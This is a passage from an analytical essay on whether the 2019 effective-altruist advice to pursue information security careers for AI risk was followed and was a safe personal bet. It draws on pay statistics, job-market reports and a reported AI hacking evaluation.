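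80,000 Hours suggested that beginners join a research fellowship, work at a leading academic group, or quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. It no longer told them to begin with several years at a company like Google.

### People who took the advice

The clearest case of someone acting on the argument is a reader who commented under the original post that it had caused them to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday. This was almost exactly the training that Zabel and Muehlhauser had recommended. Another reader later asked how the move had gone and where the person had ended up, but got no reply there. We therefore can't tell whether the rotation led to a career in security, let alone one concerned with catastrophic risk.

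Other signs of interest are harder to interpret. By December 2019 there was a Facebook group for effective altruists interested in security careers, and Clinton later gave it an hour's training on running a security team whose members work in different places. A commenter also created a survey on what was stopping people from entering the field, particularly whether money would help. Staff at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours could see the answers, but nobody seems to have published them. Nor does anyone seem to have published the responses to the form that 80,000 Hours used to collect the names of interested readers. One reader complained that the form required a Google account, which people who care about privacy might refuse to use, so it may have missed some of the best candidates.

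Clinton's book club was a more serious attempt at training. It began on 1 April 2023, the month in which 80,000 Hours promoted the path, and planned about 11 online meetings over 22 weeks to discuss a manual on security and reliability at Google. Members had one to two hours of reading before each meeting. Clinton described this as the theory from the first five months of his 18-month programme. The club was unsuitable for many of the people the career advice attracted. When someone asked which parts would be too hard for recent graduates, he answered, "Unfortunately, all of it." He thought participants needed about three years of practical engineering experience. The club had members in the United States, Britain and Australia. People later asked how the first round had gone, but apparently got no public answer.

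Clinton moved to Anthropic that same month. He had worked in security for 11 years, so the 2019 post did not make him a security expert. Still, his move looks the most like a result of the argument, because he was the sort of senior recruit that Open Philanthropy had failed to find and he already had ties to effective altruism. While still at Google, he had explained why people in his position tended to stay there. He roughly estimated that someone who left a top technology company for an effective altruist start-up, and returned two years later when it failed, would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings. It is not clear what changed his mind, but Anthropic was a much less risky employer than the start-ups he was describing.

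The other early figures at Anthropic are also hard to count as people the argument persuaded. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan (2024) said Ladish had helped build the company's information security team and now directed Palisade Research, which studies how well AI systems can attack computers. His career fits the 2019 case very well, but he had helped with both the post and the 80,000 Hours review, so he was one of the people making the argument. DasSarma told Wiblin that she got her job through a friend at another AI institute, who heard that Anthropic needed help with infrastructure and suggested her. She had read about AI safety on the discussion site LessWrong as a teenager, but did not mention the post when she described how she came to the job.

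### Paying for the move

Besides giving advice, later organisations talked to career changers individually, introduced them to employers and sometimes paid them.

Heron is the closest thing to a dedicated career service for information security. Chaver sent her readers there for advice, and told people who needed time to prepare that they could apply to Coefficient Giving for money to cover the transition. Heron's fellowship paid participants $1,000 to $2,000 for each project stage they completed, and offered work spaces in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. For someone with a well-paid job, its part-time schedule matters more than the stipend, because they can try AI security without resigning. Applications for one round closed in late December 2025.

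DasSarma had tried to help less experienced people. She co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that provides computing power to academic AI safety researchers and received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it was looking to hire one junior engineer, whom she was willing to train herself. She hoped that people who learned there would stay in AI safety.

Funders could also buy security directly. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $206,464 to Wavefront Security to subsidise services for non-profits with high-impact goals. At $200 an hour, the rate a commenter quoted under the 2019 post, this would cover about 1,000 hours of work, or half a year for one full-time consultant. It would cover more hours if the non-profits paid part of the bill. Some of them probably needed only a few days of competent help, and for them the grant was faster than waiting for an altruist to finish training.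 It was less suited to the unusual needs for which Open Philanthropy itself had found consultants inadequate.

### Did the advice cause any of this?

Nobody appears to have counted the people who changed career because of the post or because of 80,000 Hours. Chaver's estimate of 120 people covers everyone working on her chosen problems, whatever their reason. The Forum lists more than 40 later posts and comments that link to the post, including cross-posts and translations into Japanese and Italian. People evidently kept reading it for years, but the links don't show what readers did next.

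The growth of the field is also weak evidence that readers followed the advice, because AI companies were hiring anyway. Each year they had more money, more valuable models and more attackers to worry about. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months before 80,000 Hours made security a priority path, so a rise in applications during 2023 could have come from either event. 80,000 Hours made that change partly because AI companies had said they could not fill their security jobs, so hiring would have grown alongside the advice even if no reader had acted on it.

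The Google employee's comment avoids some of these problems because the employee named the cause at the time. But to make the world safer, the employee still had to finish the training, find a job that mattered, stay in it, and do it better than whoever would otherwise have had it. The public evidence doesn't show whether any of this happened.

On the other hand, the advice could have had a considerable effect without leaving much trace. Imagine that it led 200 people to start training, that half finished, and that a quarter of those found work on the problems Chaver listed:

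200 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 25 people

That would be about a fifth of her 120 contributors, and there might be no more public evidence than there is now. People who work in security have good reasons not to describe their jobs on an internet forum, and those who gave up rarely announce it. A shortage of success stories is therefore weak evidence that the advice failed, though the numbers here are invented and aren't evidence that it worked. Asking people in the field what brought them there would be a much better test, and it would not be difficult because there are so few of them.

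### A warning about too many recruits

The best hint that the advice changed more than a few minds comes from a mentor who had advised effective altruists on technology careers for several years, mostly at conferences. The mentor wrote on the Forum that people in security and other IT jobs used to ask whether they should retrain as machine learning researchers, and were often relieved to hear that they could stay where they were. After the community began to pay more attention to security and AI, people often asked how to retrain as security specialists instead, and the mentor worried that too many were following the advice.

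The mentor argued that having too many security professionals would be bad even for security. Systems are safer when the people who build and run them are competent, and a specialist who arrives later can do only a limited amount to secure them. An organisation with a general technology team and one security specialist is therefore likely to be more secure than one with a security team but no other technical staff. Organisations working on AI risk also needed engineers to build and maintain their cloud systems, including those used to test AI models. The mentor still called security a great choice, but told people already building careers in software engineering, IT operations or infrastructure that they did not need to switch.

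The mentor was warning about the balance of skills, not claiming that there were already too many security people. DasSarma's experience at Anthropic supports the warning. She said that infrastructure and security "run hand in hand", that strong software engineers could move into infrastructure fairly easily, and that they would face less competition there than for ordinary programming jobs. Later evidence gives little sign of a general surplus. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported shortages across AI security, most acutely in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. An engineer who had kept building large computer systems instead of retraining would have been well placed for infrastructure security.

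The risk of oversupply is greater for beginners. Someone who started training when 80,000 Hours promoted the path in April 2023 had at most three years and eight months of experience by December 2026. That may be too little for the mid-career jobs that Chaver found hardest to fill, and the review that newcomers now read first describes security experience before entering the field as "extremely helpful".

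## Was a security career a safe bet for the person who took it?

Zabel and Muehlhauser ended their 2019 case by writing that people who gained the skills but never worked on catastrophic risk could still have a "highly lucrative career". They expected the shortage of experts that had frustrated their own search to help their readers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours gave this fallback as one reason it felt comfortable recommending the path, which it said had "limited personal downsides".

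Someone can reasonably accept long odds of getting a very useful job if failing to get it would do them little harm. But the fallback doesn't cover everyone who fails. In the earlier example of 200 imaginary people who start training, 100 finish and 25 of those find work on catastrophic risk. The other 75 who finish can use their skills in other jobs, but the 100 who drop out may have few new skills to use. Zabel and Muehlhauser limited their claim to people who "gain the relevant skills", while 80,000 Hours wrote as if anyone who followed its advice would gain them.

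### The costs they admitted

Zabel and Muehlhauser warned that the training would be hard, so dropping out was a real possibility. When a reader asked why it would be so hard, one of them cited mainly the technical difficulty, but also the strain of keeping secrets for long periods and the unusual mix of talents required. Someone who already had a technical background could probably return to their old work if they failed, so they would lose time and fees but not their livelihood.

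Those who succeeded might still wait years for a relevant job. People who do confidential work may also be unable to show their next employer what they have done, a drawback that Zabel and Muehlhauser did not mention.

In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours described further drawbacks for people who do get an AI security job. Their colleagues may know little about security, so they may have to work without much feedback. AI also changes so fast that what they build may soon be obsolete, or may never get much use.

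### Well paid compared with what?

The pay claim has held up. In January 2023, Bloomfield cited a US median of over $100,000 a year for information security analysts in 2021. By May 2025 the median had risen by up to 29%, before adjusting for inflation, to $129,180, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. That is about two and a half times the median for all American workers.

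The personal downside depends on what the person would have earned otherwise. The table uses the Bureau's 2025 figures to compare median pay for analysts with median pay in related occupations.

| Occupation | Median pay | Difference on becoming a median security analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Computer support specialist | $62,890 | +$66,290 |
| Network or systems administrator | $99,130 | +$30,050 |
| Software developer or tester | $134,040 | −$4,860 |
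| Computer research scientist | $140,300 | −$11,120 |

For someone in IT support, moving into security brings a large pay rise even if the work never involves catastrophic risk. A software developer gets no pay rise on average, because software development already pays well. Developers were an obvious audience for the post, which was aimed at people with technical backgrounds.

Newcomers also start below the median. The lowest-paid tenth of analysts earned less than $75,090, and a developer on median pay starting again at that level would give up about $59,000 a year until promoted. The best-paid tenth earned more than $199,850. A trainee should not have counted on the seven-figure salaries that Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned for talented experts.

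People who get jobs in AI security don't necessarily take a pay cut. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that even non-profits and small companies in the field could match ordinary security salaries, that the leading AI companies "pay a lot", and that only government jobs paid less.

### Slower growth in a bigger profession

In 2023, 80,000 Hours cited an official US projection that analysts' jobs would grow 35% between 2021 and 2031. A later projection was 29% for 2024 to 2034, according to *Texas Employment Trends* in the careers database O*NET OnLine. The newest, from August 2026, is 21% for 2025 to 2035.

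The most recent drop in projected growth, to 21%, is mostly due to a higher starting number, as the number of analysts rose from 182,800 in 2024 to 192,900 in 2025. The Bureau has barely changed its view of how large the profession will get. It now projects 233,400 jobs, compared with 234,900 in the previous projection. The 21% growth rate is still far above the 6% it expects for computer occupations in general and the 3% it expects for all jobs.

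The Bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year. Growth accounts for about 4,100 of them, and the rest are to replace people who retire or change occupation. An employer who loses an experienced analyst will often want another experienced one, so beginners can't assume all these openings are for them. The Bureau notes that analysts typically need related work experience as well as a degree, and that many come from jobs such as network administration.

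### Getting the first job

By 2026 security jobs were harder to get than in 2019, when Schneier told Wiblin and Harris that employers were short of people "at all levels". American employers advertised 235,786 security jobs between January and September, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). The firm classed only 9.5% of them, roughly 22,400, as entry level.

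The fall is partly a return to normal after an unusually good year. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, pointed out that the total was only about 4% lower than in 2024, although still the lowest in the four years CyberSN had tracked. The figures count advertisements rather than people hired. They also cover a much wider range of jobs than the Bureau's, including sales staff and lawyers, so they do not contradict its projection for analysts.

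Senior-titled security roles in the G7 countries grew by 65%, while junior ones grew by 5.9%, according to research reported in SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year. In an accompanying survey, employers struggled most to find hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth in security (48%) in junior candidates. A beginner can practise with AI agents at home, but technical depth usually takes years to develop.

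Markovic (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* that Cisco led the research. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in reports of unmet need. The research's finding that even junior roles grew is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall CyberSN reported, though the two covered different sets of countries. Both sets of figures suggest that employers mostly want experienced people.

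Seniority doesn't guarantee stability either. Advertisements for chief information security officers fell by 38.9% from their 2025 record, to near their 2024 level, then rose by 19.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, told Zorz that turnover among other executives had probably delayed hiring. She also thought some companies might have cut the post and then found they couldn't manage without it.

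The safety of a security career depends heavily on getting a first job. Beginners face a weak market in the ordinary security jobs meant as a fallback, much as they do in AI security, which 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 had "far more junior than senior talent". A new graduate turned down by an AI company for lack of experience may therefore be turned down by a bank for the same reason. But someone who does get a first job at the bank gains the experience that AI companies want, and can use it to apply to them again.

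### If AI can do the work

Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that some researchers saw automated hacking and defence as one of the most likely ways for AI to transform the world before AGI. By December 2026, automated attack was well advanced. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

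In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A security analyst on median US pay earns $168 in less than three hours.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended, so they started like an attacker who was already partly inside. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

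Still, 80,000 Hours had written earlier in 2026 that AI could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. The Institute's result made that judgement out of date, at least for a simulated network with these advantages. More surprises of this kind are likely over a career that lasts decades.

One reading is that AI will replace much of what security staff do. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, do the work closest to the Institute's test. According to Zorz, US job advertisements for them fell by nearly half in a year, about twice the fall for security jobs overall. That fits this reading, but the figures don't show why employers advertised less, and most of the fall came before the Institute's test.

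On the other reading, cheap attacks will make defenders more valuable. Constantin reported that after the Institute published its result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects greater use of AI to increase the need for security. Advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026, to about 2,400, but advertisements for all security jobs fell by more than 84,000.

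Both readings can be partly right, since the number of jobs depends on how much security work there is and how much of it people still do. Suppose that AI triples the amount of work. If AI systems do 60% of it, the work left for people is:

3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times today's amount

If they do 80% of it, the answer is:

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times today's amount

The same increase in attacks could therefore lead to 20% more jobs or 40% fewer. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

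The evidence from 2026 is more about which jobs are changing than how many there will be. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, reported that AI was making technical security jobs more strategic. That fits the growth in senior roles, but it is bad news for people who would have learned the trade by starting with routine tasks.

Schneier had expected something like this in 2019. He told Wiblin and Harris that computers could usefully take over some security jobs without hurting the people in them, who would move into more human work. He thought defenders needed the automation because they often worked at human speed against attacks that happened at computer speed. His reassurance is plausible for someone with ten years' experience, but not for a beginner if the entry-level jobs have been automated.

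Schneier's most hopeful prediction is also a problem for the fallback. He thought if software could find and fix its own flaws before release, such flaws might be "a thing of the past" in 5, 10 or 20 years. The world would be much safer, but people who had trained to find those flaws would need other work, though some would still be needed to deal with dishonest insiders, careless users and devices too old to update.

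### When the fallback job changes little

A fallback career can provide an income without doing much good. Bloomfield warned that in security teams that exist mainly for compliance, applying standards without caring about the result often leads to "security theatre", measures that look protective but protect little.

Beginners are especially likely to end up near this kind of work. CyberSN classed 24.1% of postings in governance, risk and compliance as entry level, compared with 7.3% in defence, which covers building and running protections. Compliance had about 8,400 entry-level postings and defence had 7,100, although defence had nearly three times as many postings overall. Compliance's share of all security postings rose from 9.4% in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026. According to Zorz, much of the increase came from postings for lawyers specialising in privacy and cybersecurity, so not all of it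 created openings for people with technical training.

Compliance work can improve security, and someone who learns to audit a bank might later audit an AI company. But an altruist who takes a compliance job only because it is available may spend years writing documents that don't prevent attacks.

Bloomfield reassured altruists that security work carries less risk of doing harm than other technology jobs, because a break-in often hurts outsiders, such as customers who trusted a company with their private information. Protecting those people is worthwhile even if the company does little good. Bloomfield also suggested earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating part of the salary. An analyst earning the 2025 median salary who gave away 10% would donate about $12,900 a year, but a software developer giving the same share could donate slightly more without retraining.

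The best-paid fallback job may not be the most useful one. Schneier wanted more technologists to help human rights groups, legislators and journalists, but he told Wiblin and Harris that this work paid less than corporate jobs and was not yet "a viable career path". The people who did it had each found their own way into it. Anyone who counted on both a high salary and a worthy cause was taking more risk than the 2019 post described.

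### Choosing work one enjoys

Schneier advised choosing work that excites you over the supposed optimum, partly because, he argued, you do better "for yourself and the world" that way. He also argued that someone miserable in the best job might have been very happy in the second best. Security offers plenty of choice, from advanced mathematics and hacking to policy and helping ordinary users.

He gave no evidence for this, and the difference between jobs can be too large for enthusiasm to make up. If protecting a leading AI model does ten times as much good as protecting a human rights group, an engineer who is bored at the AI company would do more good at the human rights group only if boredom made them less than a tenth as effective. Schneier would probably have rejected that comparison, because he did not think AI catastrophes deserved such priority.

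His advice is stronger for people who have not yet been offered the important job. Liking the work for its own sake matters a great deal for the 75 people in the example who finish training and have to look for ordinary security work. 80,000 Hours agreed with him on this point, telling readers in 2023 not to enter the field if they wouldn't be happy doing the work. A developer who already enjoyed programming, earned as much as security would pay and had no particular interest in security stood to lose more by switching than the phrase "limited personal downsides" implied.
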